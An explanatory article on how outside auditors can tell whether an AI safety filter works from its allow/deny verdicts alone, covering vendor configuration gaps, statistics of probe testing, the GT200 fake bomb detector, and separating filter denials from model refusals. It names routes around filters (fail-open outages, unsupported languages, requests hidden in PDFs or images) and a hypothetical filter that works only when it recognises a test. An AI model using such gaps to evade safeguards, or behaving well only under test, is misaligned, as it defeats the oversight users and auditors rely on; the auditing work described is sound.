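# Auditing a runtime safety filter from outside when only its verdicts are visible

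## What a safety filter does and how it can end up allowing everything

A runtime safety filter is a classifier, separate from the AI model it runs alongside, that allows or denies the model's inputs, its outputs, or both. Vendors often sell it as a "guardrail". Each decision to allow or deny an item is called a verdict. The filter's operator can read its scores, logs and settings, but a business that rents the model, a regulator or a member of the public sees less, often only the verdicts. This makes it hard for them to detect a filter that allows everything, because most requests to an AI model are harmless, and on harmless requests such a filter nearly always gives the same verdict as a good one. An outside auditor tries to tell the two apart without access to the filter's internals.

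### Where the filter sits and what an outsider sees

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, rents out AI models through a service called Bedrock and sells a filter for them called Bedrock Guardrails. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the filter first checks the user's input against every policy the customer has configured, running the checks in parallel to save time. If the input breaks a policy, the service discards whatever the model was producing and sends the user a message that the customer wrote in advance. If the input passes, the model answers and the filter checks the answer too. If the answer breaks a policy, the service replaces it with the prewritten message or masks the personal details in it. Otherwise, the user receives the answer unchanged.

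A filter may check only requests or only responses. MuleSoft's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Policy* describes a connector for the same Amazon filter, built into the gateway software that MuleSoft sells for routing traffic between programs. The connector has separate switches for requests and responses, and a customer can turn on either alone. AI agents, which act through tools such as search engines and databases, have more places to check. Microsoft's overview of Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, lists four: the user's input, the agent's call to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output.

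The classifier produces a grade, and a threshold turns the grade into a verdict. Microsoft's filter grades how severe the content is, while Google's grades how likely it is to be unsafe. These two measures can rank the same content differently. In an example from Google's *Safety settings*, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although a reader might find the second sentence more severe.

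How much of this an outsider can see varies widely. The most informative filters return an explicit flag. MuleSoft's gateway labels each response it checks "allow" or "reject" and gives the reason for any rejection. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when the company's classifiers cut off an answer from its model Claude, the program that requested it receives a stop reason of "refusal". Other filters use error codes. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a denied prompt returns HTTP 400, the web's standard code for a bad request, while a denied answer returns the ordinary success code with a note that the content filter ended it. People who use a finished product are more likely to see a canned message, such as OpenAI's "This content can't be shown".

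Sometimes only the final answer is visible. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* covers users who complained that ChatGPT was moving them to a more conservative model whenever a conversation turned to sensitive subjects. Some mechanism had sorted those conversations, but the users saw only the answers. The main model can also refuse a request itself (a model refusal), which can look much like the filter's work from outside.

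### Measuring verdicts against correct verdicts

To judge a filter, an auditor needs to compare its verdict on each item with the correct one. Each of these verdicts is either allow or deny, so the results fit in a table of four cells. The table below covers 10,000 items, of which the filter should deny 100.

| | Filter should deny | Filter should allow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter denies | 78 | 198 | 276 |
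| Filter allows | 22 | 9,702 | 9,724 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of items deserving denial that the filter does deny, here 78 of 100, or 78%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it denies, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Discrimination is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, so 76 percentage points. Prevalence is the share of all traffic that deserves denial, 1% in this example, and the denial rate is the share of all traffic that the filter denies, 2.76%. One formula ties them together:

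denial rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

With the numbers above, the filter denies 0.01 × 0.78 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0276 of all items, or 276 in every 10,000. About 72% of those denials (198 of 276) fall on harmless items because harmless items far outnumber harmful ones, even though the filter denies only 2% of them.

The prevalence is invented, but the two error rates are based on figures for a real product. AWS's *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) reports recall (sensitivity) of over 78% and balanced accuracy of over 88% for the Standard tier of its filter in the 14 most common languages. Balanced accuracy is the average of the sensitivity and the share of harmless items that the filter allows. Discrimination is therefore twice the balanced accuracy minus one, or 2 × 0.88 − 1 = 0.76. Subtracting that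 from the sensitivity of 0.78 leaves a false-positive rate of 0.02, or 2%. AWS gave both figures as minimums, so the 2% is only illustrative, and AWS ran the tests itself. Still, this is roughly the performance a vendor advertises for a working filter, and it means missing about one harmful item in five.

### Vacuous filters

A filter is vacuous if its verdict does not depend on the content. The usual case is a filter that allows everything, which has zero sensitivity, a zero false-positive rate and zero discrimination.

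A filter that always denies is just as vacuous. Both rates are then 100% and the difference is again zero, though customers would notice within minutes. A filter could also ignore the content and deny each item at random with a probability of 2.76%. On 10,000 items it would deny 276 on average, as many as the filter in the table, so the totals in the right-hand column would look the same for both. But it would catch, on average, fewer than three of the 100 harmful items, while the working filter catches 78.

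Plain accuracy is an even worse guide, because a vacuous filter, which always allows, can score higher than a working one. In the example, 99% of the traffic is harmless, so the vacuous filter gives the correct verdict 99% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the working filter.

Every vacuous filter has zero discrimination, but a filter can have almost no discrimination without being vacuous. A filter that denied all messages with an even number of letters would depend on the content and still deny harmful and harmless messages at about the same rate. The difference hardly matters for safety, since neither filter protects anyone, but it matters for diagnosis because the vacuous filter is broken, while the letter-counting filter is running the wrong test.

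A filter can also allow everything in one slice of the traffic and work well elsewhere. Overall sensitivity is an average over the slices, weighted by each slice's share of the harmful items. If a tenth of the harmful items are in a language that the filter lets through unchecked, and sensitivity is 78% everywhere else, overall sensitivity is 0.9 × 78% = 70.2%. An auditor who measures only overall sensitivity would see a slightly weaker filter and miss that it blocks nothing in that language.

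### How a filter comes to allow everything

Most of the ways a filter can end up allowing everything involve no bad faith, and vendors document several of them in their own manuals. A provider could also rig a filter to work only under test.

A filter can end up allowing everything if it runs in a mode that records harm without stopping it. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists three actions a customer can choose: block, mask and detect. In detect mode, the filter takes no action but records what it found in the trace, a diagnostic record returned with the response. In AWS's example, the trace shows that the filter detected violence and that the action was "NONE". This mode is useful for trying out settings before they affect anyone, but harmful content will keep getting through if nobody turns blocking on afterwards.

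Some customers may start out with a filter that detects but doesn't block, without having chosen that mode. Google's cloud business sells a filter named Model Armor, and Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* gives the command that connects it to Google's Gemini models for a whole project. That command turns on inspection only, so the filter blocks nothing until the administrator runs a second command. Microsoft is stricter and must approve customers before they can switch to "annotate only" for the OpenAI models on its cloud. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes a service that only detects. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for each check and leaves the threshold and the blocking to the customer's own code. Without blocking, the verdict that reaches the user in all of these cases is "allow", however good the classifier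 is.

A filter can also exist without being attached to anything. On Bedrock, a guardrail normally takes effect only when the customer's program refers to it in the call to the model, and a developer can forget to do so. In Foundry, creating a guardrail and assigning it are separate steps, and Microsoft advises customers whose changes seem to have no effect to check that the guardrail is assigned to the correct model or agent. Microsoft also warns that an agent's guardrail overrides the one on the underlying model, so a company that puts a strict filter on its model and a lax one on the agent gets the lax one. A Foundry model without a custom guardrail gets Microsoft's default one, but a call to Gemini with no template, no project-wide setting and no built-in filter configured relies only on the model's own behaviour.

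AWS has since addressed the problem of the forgotten reference with a policy that lets a company's central account impose a guardrail on every Bedrock model call in the organisation (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026). Developers can still make smaller omissions. According to AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, developers who use certain types of call have to mark which part of the prompt came from the user. If they don't, the filter does not screen for prompt attacks, which are attempts to talk the model out of its rules.

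In the forum thread *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working*, Klymok (2025), a customer, described a filter set to block medium-severity content in both prompts and responses and attached to the model behind an agent. Klymok tried to trigger every category, and the agent answered normally each time. A Microsoft moderator replied that other users had reported similar trouble and that the older agent workflow might not be enforcing the filter as expected. If so, the settings page showed a working filter while the agent ran without one. The thread doesn't establish this, because the moderator was passing on a suspicion that the product team had yet to confirm, and Klymok did not post the test prompts, which may have been too mild for a medium threshold.

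A filter can also end up allowing everything if its threshold is gradually loosened, which lowers its sensitivity and false-positive rate together until both reach zero. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a filter at "Low" strength blocks only what the classifier rates as harmful with high confidence, "High" blocks anything rated harmful with even low confidence, and "None" allows everything. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, Google turns the adjustable filters off by default because it considers the models' own behaviour sufficient for most uses. Customers cannot turn off protections against core harms such as child endangerment.

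The labels are also easy to misread. "High" is the strictest setting on Bedrock but the loosest in Foundry, where it flags only the most severe content. Microsoft's table labels Foundry's "High" setting "Most restrictive" and its "Low" setting, which flags everything from low severity up, "Least restrictive", contradicting the descriptions next to those labels. A customer who trusted the table's labels would choose the weakest filter available while trying to choose the strongest.

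A filter can also let traffic through unchecked when it fails or takes too long, if the system is set to allow this, which is known as failing open. MuleSoft leaves the choice to the customer. By default, its gateway rejects a request with an error code if Amazon's filter returns an error or takes longer than five seconds. With the "Fail Open" option on, the request goes ahead unmoderated. MuleSoft's sample configuration for high availability turns the option on and cuts the time limit to three seconds, so when the filter is slow, requests go through unmoderated sooner.

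Microsoft states that when its filter is down or cannot finish in time, the filter fails open and the request completes without filtering. The response carries the usual success code, so developers can tell only by checking the filter results field for an error message saying that the contents were not filtered. Model Armor behaves similarly when it is unreachable or hits an internal error, and Google Cloud acknowledges that this can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses.

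If outages affect harmful and harmless traffic equally, a filter that is down for 5% of the traffic loses 5% of its discrimination, which falls from 76 points to about 72. The average loss is small, but the filter allows everything during an outage. Google's platform also skips the check in any region where the platform operates but Model Armor is not available, so the filter never runs there.

Unsupported languages leave more permanent gaps. AWS states in *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* that guardrails are "ineffective" in languages outside its lists. For harmful content, the older Classic tier covers English, French and Spanish. The Standard tier covers dozens more, but the list depends on the type of check. Zulu, Hausa and Amharic are listed for denied topics but not for content filters, so a company could ban investment advice in Zulu and have no effective filter for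 hate speech in the same conversation. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters on eight languages and warns that quality might vary in others, which suggests the filters are weaker there but not necessarily absent.

Whether a filter checks content also depends on the format. Microsoft's filter does not apply to audio models such as the speech recogniser Whisper. Google Cloud's integrations scan only text, except for one that also scans documents but ignores the images inside them. On the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, a request that the filter would deny in the chat box can get past it inside a PDF. MuleSoft's connector checks responses that are sent all at once, but not those streamed to the screen as the model writes them.

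Even changing models can lead a developer to remove the filter. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists models that do not work with guardrails, including OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5. TwelveLabs' video model Pegasus supports them in version 1.2 but not in version 1.5. A request that names a guardrail alongside one of the listed models fails with an error. Deleting the guardrail from the request makes it succeed, and a developer in a hurry could easily do that after an upgrade.

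### The customer and the regulator

The customer here is a business that builds a product on someone else's model and filter. It can send any traffic within its quota, and on Bedrock it can submit text directly to the filter without calling a model. It can often also see the settings, traces, error fields and, from Microsoft, a severity grade even for content the filter allowed. A customer can therefore rule out many of the causes above by checking, for example, whether the filter is attached and whether it is in inspect-only mode.

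Settings show only what somebody configured, and Klymok's looked right. They also reveal little about the underlying classifier. AWS updates its classifiers automatically and advises customers to keep testing. On Microsoft's forum, a customer posting as jaehyung1.lee found that content the filter used to block was now passing, and asked whether a history of changes existed and whether the filter had become more accurate or less sensitive. The customer could not tell which from the verdicts alone.

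A regulator may have legal powers that customers lack, such as the power to demand internal documents, and these vary by country. But a regulator normally sees the product as a user does, through an app that a customer built. The app's developer decides what the user sees. Flags and error codes go to the developer's program, which can drop them, and on Bedrock the developer also writes the blocked message. When Microsoft's filter fails open, the developer can find an error message in the response, but the user sees a normal reply.

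The regulator also doesn't know what the filter was meant to deny. In Google's example, a developer writing video game dialogue may reasonably allow more content that rates as dangerous. If a violent passage gets through, the developer can check whether the threshold permits it, but the regulator sees only an "allow", which could come from a vacuous filter or from a working one with a permissive setting.

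## How much a set of verdicts can prove

A regulator who sees a filter allow a violent passage learns a little about the filter, but several different filters would have allowed it. An auditor can learn more by sending probes, which are test inputs whose correct verdicts the auditor has decided beforehand, and asking which kind of filter would probably have given the resulting verdicts.

Four hypotheses cover most of the possibilities. The filter may work, denying most harmful items and few harmless ones. It may be weak, examining the content but missing most of what it should deny, because the classifier is poor or the threshold is too loose. It may be vacuous, which usually means it allows everything. Or it may be a test-recognising filter, which behaves like a working one on inputs or accounts it classifies as tests and allows everything else.

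### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another:

likelihood ratio = probability of the observation if hypothesis A is true ÷ probability of the observation if hypothesis B is true

Suppose a working filter denies 78% of harmful probes, as in the earlier example. It then allows a given harmful probe with probability 0.22, while a vacuous filter, which allows everything, does so with probability 1. One allowed probe therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.22, or about 4.5, in favour of the vacuous filter. A ratio of 1 would mean the observation was equally probable under both hypotheses and gave the auditor no reason to prefer either.

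The ratio tells the auditor how far to move, but the auditor still needs a starting point. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, combines the two:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

If the results are independent, their ratios multiply. Three allowed probes in a row give a combined ratio of about 94 (1 ÷ 0.22³). An auditor who first thought a working filter was 15 times as probable as a vacuous one would now think the vacuous filter was about six times as probable as the working one.

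The table below shows the same calculation for all four hypotheses. The starting beliefs are invented, the weak filter has a sensitivity of 20%, and the test-recognising filter recognises every probe.

| Hypothesis | Chance of denying a harmful probe | Starting belief | After 1 denial | After 3 allowed, none denied | After 10 allowed, none denied | After 20 allowed, none denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
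| Works | 78% | 75% | 89.4% | 5.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Weak | 20% | 15% | 4.6% | 56.8% | 24.4% | 3.3% |
| Vacuous (always allows) | 0% | 5% | 0% | 36.9% | 75.6% | 96.7% |
| Test-recognising | 78% | 5% | 6.0% | 0.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

If a filter allows three probes, it is probably not a working filter, but the auditor should still think it more likely to be weak than to block nothing. Telling those two apart takes a longer run of allowed probes, because a weak filter also allows most probes.

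### One denial against a run of allowed probes

A single denial refutes "always allows", provided the auditor is sure that it came from the filter and not from the main model. One denial proves little else. A filter with sensitivity *s* denies a harmful probe with probability *s*, so a denial is only 3.9 times as likely at a sensitivity of 78% as at 20%. A filter that ignored the content and denied items at random could also produce a denial.

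*Pass-Fail Testing* (Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues, 2009) sets out the statistics that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses for contraband detectors. By its definition of confidence, one success in one trial establishes a detection rate of at least 5% with 95% confidence. That is some evidence that a filter works, but too little to justify buying it.

Allowed probes never settle the matter so abruptly. If the filter's sensitivity is *s*, the probability that it allows *n* harmful probes in a row is

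(1 − *s*)ⁿ

A filter with a sensitivity of 50% would allow all ten probes with probability 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. A vacuous filter would always allow all ten, so this result favours a vacuous filter over one with 50% sensitivity by about a thousand to one. A filter with a sensitivity of 5% would allow all ten about 60% of the time, so the same result is only weak evidence against it, with a ratio of 1.7.

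### How many probes an auditor needs

An auditor can turn this formula around to plan a test. Let *d* be the accepted chance of error, meaning the chance that a filter with sensitivity *s* allows every probe by luck. The auditor needs enough probes to make (1 − *s*)ⁿ no larger than *d*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* = ln(*d*) ÷ ln(1 − *s*), rounded up

Gilliam and colleagues give the same formula for false alarms but write *d* as one minus the confidence level. The table shows how many probes the filter must allow, with no denials, before an auditor can rule out a given sensitivity or anything higher.

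| Sensitivity to rule out | Allowed probes needed at *d* = 5% | Allowed probes needed at *d* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 78% or more | 2 | 4 |
| 50% or more | 5 | 7 |
| 20% or more | 14 | 21 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 90 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 459 |

Catching a filter that somebody forgot to switch on takes few probes. If the vendor's 78% applies to the auditor's probes, two allowed probes are enough to make a working filter improbable. Showing that a filter does almost nothing takes many more, because the number of probes grows roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ *s*. Ruling out a sensitivity of 0.1% takes 2,995 probes at *d* = 5%, and no finite number rules out every sensitivity above zero, so the auditor has to choose the smallest sensitivity that matters. Gilliam and colleagues advise testers to look for an alternative to pass-fail testing when their requirements lead to impossibly large samples.

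The probability that the filter is any good depends on the auditor's starting belief as well as on *d*, though *d* is easily misread as that probability. Suppose the filter allows all ten probes, and it must be either vacuous or 50% sensitive. An auditor who gave the two even odds should now be 99.9% sure the filter is vacuous. An auditor who began with good reason to put the chance of a vacuous filter at 1 in 10,000 should now put it at about 9%.

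*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a paper on estimating the probability of events that have not yet happened, recommends stating such prior information openly. It warns that starting beliefs meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting recommendations, and that a cautious upper bound can mislead when used in a later calculation. That mistake is easy to make in a filter audit. After 59 allowed probes, the upper bound on sensitivity is 5%. A company that put this 5% into its risk forecast would be counting on the filter to stop one harmful item in 20, when it may well stop none.

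The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and that the probability of detection stays constant. A filter will usually give the same verdict on the same text, so sending one probe 59 times is little better than sending it once. Rewordings of a request also tend to share a verdict, though less reliably. If an auditor makes 60 probes by rewording five requests 12 times each, and rewordings of a request always share a verdict, the test contains only five independent results. If the filter allows all the probes, the test rules out a sensitivity of about 45% or more, whereas 60 separate requests would have ruled out 5% or more. The probability of detection can also change during the test. A test that runs for weeks on a filter with automatic updates, such as AWS's, may mix results from two different classifiers.

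### The rule of three

A filter that denies every harmful probe might still miss other harmful items. If its miss rate (one minus the sensitivity) is *m*, it denies *n* probes in a row with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for a small *m* gives an upper bound of about 3 ÷ *n* on the miss rate, because ln(0.05) is close to −3.

If a filter misses none of n probes, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 probes, the bound is about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who might conclude that a complication they had not yet seen never happens. With only ten probes, the rule gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

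A perfect score on a small test is weaker evidence than it looks. Lukow and Weatherall (2022) point out in *Statistical analysis for explosives detection system test and evaluation* that three detections out of three do not assure even a 50% detection rate, and that 18 out of 20, an observed rate of 90%, shows with 90% confidence only that the true rate is at least 75%.

The bound applies only to the population from which the auditor drew the probes. Three hundred English probes provide no evidence about a language in which the filter does not run. Lukow and Weatherall show how pooling results can hide this kind of gap. An imaginary detector finds the same explosive in nine of ten trials on each of two surfaces, but in only four of ten on a third. The pooled rate is 22 out of 30, or 73%, which describes none of the three surfaces well. If the surface made no difference, results this uneven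 would be improbable (a standard test gives *p* = 0.022), so Lukow and Weatherall would report the third surface separately. An auditor who tests a filter in several languages can run the same check before combining the results.

### Why harmless controls are necessary

So far all the probes have been harmful, and a filter that denies everything gets a perfect score on such a test. Three hundred denials out of 300 would correctly bound that filter's miss rate at 1%, even though the product would be useless.

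An audit needs harmless controls, which the filter should allow, as well as harmful probes. One allowed control shows that the filter doesn't deny everything, and one denied harmful probe shows that it doesn't allow everything. Lukow and Weatherall recommend testing explosives detectors on samples without explosives for the same reason, and Gilliam and colleagues treat detection and false alarms as separate requirements, each with its own sample size.

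Harmless controls also help detect a filter that denies at random. Suppose a working filter has a sensitivity of 78% and a false-positive rate of 2%, while a random one denies 78% of everything regardless of content. Both are equally likely to deny a harmful probe, so no number of harmful probes can distinguish them. The working filter allows a harmless control with a probability of 0.98, compared with 0.22 for the random one. Each allowed control therefore gives a likelihood ratio of about 4.5 in favour of the working filter, and five in a row give about 1,750.

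### The bomb detectors that detected nothing

For years, armies and police forces used explosives detectors that did not work. The GT200, made by the British company Global Technical, and the ADE 651, sold by the British businessman James McCormick, each consisted of a handle with a swivelling antenna that supposedly turned towards explosives. Sutherland (2014), in *If Karachi airport used fake bomb detectors, they should have known better*, describes the ADE 651 as a hollow box with no circuits or visible power source. Its "programmed" cards contained the tags that shops use to deter theft. McCormick charged up to £27,000 per detector. Sutherland was part of a University of Cambridge team that tested the device in double-blind trials, in which the person searching did not know where the explosives were, and found that it did no better than chance.

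Thailand's science ministry tested the GT200 on 14 February 2010. In 20 blind trials, each with explosives in one of four boxes, the operator using the device found the right box four times, according to Reuters' *THAILAND* (2010). Human Rights Watch's *Thailand* (2010) pointed out that this 20% success rate was below the 25% expected from guessing.

The binomial formula gives the probability of exactly *k* correct answers in *n* trials when each has probability *p* of being correct:

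number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n* × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

For a guesser with four boxes, *p* is 0.25. There are 4,845 ways to choose four trials out of 20, so the probability of exactly four correct is 4,845 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75¹⁶, or about 19%. A guesser would do at least as well as the GT200, getting four or more correct, about 77% of the time.

The strength of the evidence depends on how the 19% compares with the probability of the same score for a better device. The 19% alone is not enough, because even the most probable score has a fairly low probability. A device that found the right box half the time would score exactly four with a probability of only 0.46%, so the result favours guessing by about 41 to 1. For a device that was right 95% of the time, the ratio is about 3 × 10¹⁶. But for one that was right 30% of the time, barely better than guessing, it is only about 1.5. Twenty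 trials were therefore plenty to show that the GT200 was not a useful bomb detector, but far too few to show that it had no effect at all. It is similarly difficult to tell a vacuous filter from a very weak one.

The design needed no separate harmless samples because the three empty boxes served as controls. An operator had to pick one box, so a device that "found" explosives in every box would not have helped the operator choose.

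Mochán and Ramírez-Solís (2013, *Effectiveness of the GT200 Molecular Detector*) ran a trial in Mexico in 2011 that was harder to pass by luck. In each of 20 attempts, one soldier hid more than 1,600 amphetamine pills and four bullets in one of eight boxes, chosen by three coin tosses. A second soldier, kept apart from the first, searched with the GT200. The soldiers found the right box three times, against the 2.5 expected from guessing. A guesser scores exactly three about 23% of the time, and a device that is right half the time does so about 0.1% of the time, so the result is about 210 times as likely from guessing. The Thai and Mexican trials were independent, so their ratios multiply to nearly 9,000 to 1 in favour of guessing over a GT200 that is right half the time.

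Before the blind trials, Mochán and Ramírez-Solís let the operator watch where the sample went. He then found it with the GT200 four times out of four, which would happen by guessing about once in 4,000 attempts. An earlier trial in Denver had a similar result. Ken Frazier (2002), in *Sandia Lab News*, describes how Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, tested the MOLE, a similar device from the GT200's maker. A sales representative who had claimed better than 95% accuracy found the explosive five times out of five when he knew which of four boxes held it, and six times out of 20 when he did not.

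These demonstrations explain much of why users believed in the devices. A slight tilt of the hand could swing the MOLE's antenna to either side, and Mochán and Ramírez-Solís concluded that GT200 operators steer the antenna, perhaps without realising it, towards where they expect to find something. The device therefore appears to the operator to work. But if the operator already knows the answer, a success is about as likely with an empty plastic case as with a real detector, so the likelihood ratio of that success is close to 1.

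Field experience could mislead people in the same way. According to Thai PBS World's *GT200*, people credited the device with many finds in Thailand's far south, and the Mexican government's press releases claimed success in hundreds of searches. A soldier who points an antenna at a house he already suspects will sometimes be right. A list of finds also leaves out whatever the device missed. Most vehicles at a checkpoint carry no bomb, so a device that never indicates anything is right nearly every time, just like a filter that allows every request. Doubts in Thailand grew only in late 2009, when the GT200 missed a car bomb that killed one person and, two weeks later, another bomb.

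Believers also had explanations for failed tests. In Mexico, the operators blamed tiredness, the stairs and a smell of marijuana on the envelope that had held the pills. In Denver, the sales representative suggested that explosive powder had contaminated all four boxes, so Sandia analysed them and found none. Mochán and Ramírez-Solís had anticipated such explanations, so before their test they had the soldiers sign a statement that the conditions were suitable and the device should be able to find the sample. An auditor could likewise ask a filter's provider to agree in advance on what the filter should deny, but a provider that has seen the actual probes can recognise them.

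Even good evidence did not get rid of the devices. The Bangkok Post's *Government bombs out* reports that Thailand stopped buying the GT200 but security officials kept using it. According to an article excerpted in Longreads' *How a British businessman named James McCormick made millions selling fake bomb-detectors*, the makers of the MOLE protested that Sandia had mishandled its experiment and soon withdrew the product, but another detector just like it later appeared. McCormick received a ten-year prison sentence, yet The Intercept's *This Fake Bomb Detector Is Blamed for Hundreds of Deaths* (2015) found the ADE 651 and its imitations still widely used.

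### What more probes cannot prove

Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no algorithmic guardrail screening the programs an AI agent asks to run can block all programs that behave like a given dangerous one and no others. Their theorem concerns programs of unlimited size and running time and does not directly cover a classifier that reads chat messages. But an audit of either kind of filter can only estimate error rates, because no finite set of probes can rule out every miss.

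Larger samples shrink that room, but they don't help the auditor detect a filter that recognises the test. On a probe it recognises, such a filter denies with a probability of 0.78 and allows with a probability of 0.22, just as a working filter does. Either verdict therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and no number of these probes can change the odds between the two filters. In the earlier table, those odds start at 15 to 1 in favour of the working filter and stay there after every set of results. Only a probe that passes for ordinary traffic can change them. On such a probe, the test-recognising filter behaves like a vacuous one, so it is about 4.5 times as likely as a working filter to allow a harmful item.

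## Telling the filter's denials from the model's own refusals

A refused probe doesn't show that a filter is running unless the refusal came from the filter. Developers also train the main model to turn down harmful requests, so a product can refuse nearly everything it should while its filter does nothing.

Suppose the model alone refuses a share *r* of harmful probes, and the filter, which checks each probe first, has sensitivity *s*. If the two work independently, the product refuses a harmful probe with probability

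*s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*

If a cautious model refuses 91% of harmful probes by itself, the product refuses 98% with a 78% sensitive filter in front and 91% with a vacuous one. A single refusal therefore favours the working filter by a likelihood ratio of only 0.98 ÷ 0.91, or about 1.08. An answered probe favours the vacuous filter by about 4.5 to 1 (9% against 2%), but answers are rare. Both ratios also assume that the auditor knows how often the model refuses unaided. Without that figure, a product that refuses 91% of harmful probes could have a vacuous filter and a model that refuses 91%, or a 78% sensitive filter and a model that refuses 59%, and counting more refusals cannot show which.

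### Splitting the refusals

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the filter's denials and the model's refusals separately. They ran the filters themselves and sent 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark in each test condition. When a filter denied a request, it returned a fixed message and the model never received the request, so the filter and the model could not both refuse it. They counted the filter's denials by searching for exact copies of that message, because a looser match would have picked up some of the model's own refusals. An AI judge then counted the refusals among the model's answers.

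Their main comparison used one text filter, WildGuard, in front of two openly available models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. Only what the filter read changed.

| What the filter read | Filter denials per 100 requests | Model refusals per 100 requests | Filter's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder sentence, with the request in an image | 0 | All the refusals | 0% |
| A disguised request, as an attacker would send it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
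| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

A published results table would describe all three settings in the same way. But the 99% figure arises when the researchers' software gives the filter the benchmark's original wording. This cannot happen in a running product, where the filter has no access to the plain request behind a disguise. That change alone cut the share of requests that drew a harmful answer from 25–48% to 1%, and a reader would naturally credit the drop to better detection.

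The split held up well when repeated. Zhang and colleagues registered two predictions before testing them on 20 further conditions, and both held. A second full collection gave almost the same counts. The 41–45% share applies to those particular disguises, though. When WildGuard received plainly written requests as text, it denied all 100, and its share was 100%.

A filter can produce a large share of a product's refusals without preventing any harm. In another of their tests, the filter Llama Guard 3, placed in front of InternVL3, denied 81 of 100 plainly written requests and produced 84% of the product's refusals. The product gave five harmful answers with the filter and five without it, because the model would have refused nearly all the requests that the filter denied.

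### A filter that never receives the request

In the 0% setting, WildGuard could have been judging requests in images badly or not judging them at all. To find out, Zhang and colleagues ran the test again, giving WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 the same 300 image inputs: 100 harmful requests, 100 harmless ones chosen to look suspicious and 100 ordinary harmless ones. Neither filter blocked any of them, so their discrimination on images was zero. On text, WildGuard denied all 100 harmful requests and 13 of the 100 ordinary harmless ones, a discrimination of 87 points. Llama Guard 3's discrimination on text was 80 points.

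If none of 100 harmful requests were denied, the verdicts alone would only show that sensitivity is below about 3%. Zhang and colleagues could conclude more because they knew how the filters worked. Both filters accept only text, and the test software removed the image before calling them, so each filter received the same placeholder every time and could not respond to the image. They do not extend this conclusion to filters they cannot inspect, since a filter that receives an image and fails to act on it would give the same verdicts.

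The model behind the filter largely determined whether anyone would notice. The table below gives the results for harmful requests in images, 100 per row. GuardReasoner-VL is a filter that does read images. The counts in a row may not add up to 100, because some answers were neither refusals nor harmful, and the judges sometimes counted one answer as both.

| Model | Filter | Filter denials | Model refusals | Harmful answers | Harmful answers with no filter |
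|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | GuardReasoner-VL | 99 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| InternVL3 | Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 91 | 9 | 8 |
| InternVL3 | WildGuard | 0 | 91 | 7 | 8 |
| Pixtral | GuardReasoner-VL | 98 | 0 | 2 | 60 |
| Pixtral | Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 34 | 61 | 60 |
| Pixtral | WildGuard | 0 | 36 | 59 | 60 |

With InternVL3, one product refused 100 requests, nearly all of them blocked by its filter. Another refused 91, none of them blocked by its filter. A customer who saw only those totals might think the second filter was only slightly weaker than the first. With Pixtral, the same blind filters let through about 60 harmful answers in every 100.

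### Response formats

An outside auditor usually cannot count exact copies of the filter's message, because the auditor doesn't know what that message is. But some providers label the source of a refusal. Anthropic documents three formats: a classifier's denial carries the stop reason "refusal", a request that fails input validation returns a 400 error code, and a refusal written by the model arrives as ordinary text. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier's denial can also name the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio". An auditor with direct access can therefore check whether a biology probe set off the biology classifier, although some denials name no category.

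Providers label denials differently. Microsoft's service can return a 400 code for a denied prompt. Anthropic's returns a 400 code for a failed validation check and the ordinary success code for a classifier's denial, so monitoring that counts only errors will miss those denials.

Testing software can also obscure this distinction. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, publishes a testing tool called Inspect. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect labels a classifier's denial separately, but by default the test continues to scoring, where the denial typically earns zero, as a failure at the task would. Someone who read only the scores could conclude that the model was incapable of the task when a filter had blocked it.

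A label may also reflect the account's history instead of the probe. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that the company can temporarily suspend a user's or a whole organisation's access to a model when suspicious traffic exceeds certain thresholds. Requests then fail with the code "cyber_policy". For customers with zero data retention, the same code can also mark a single suspicious request. An auditor who sends many cybersecurity probes could trigger a suspension and then count every later failure as a correct denial. Harmless control requests spread through the test would expose the mistake, because they would start failing too.

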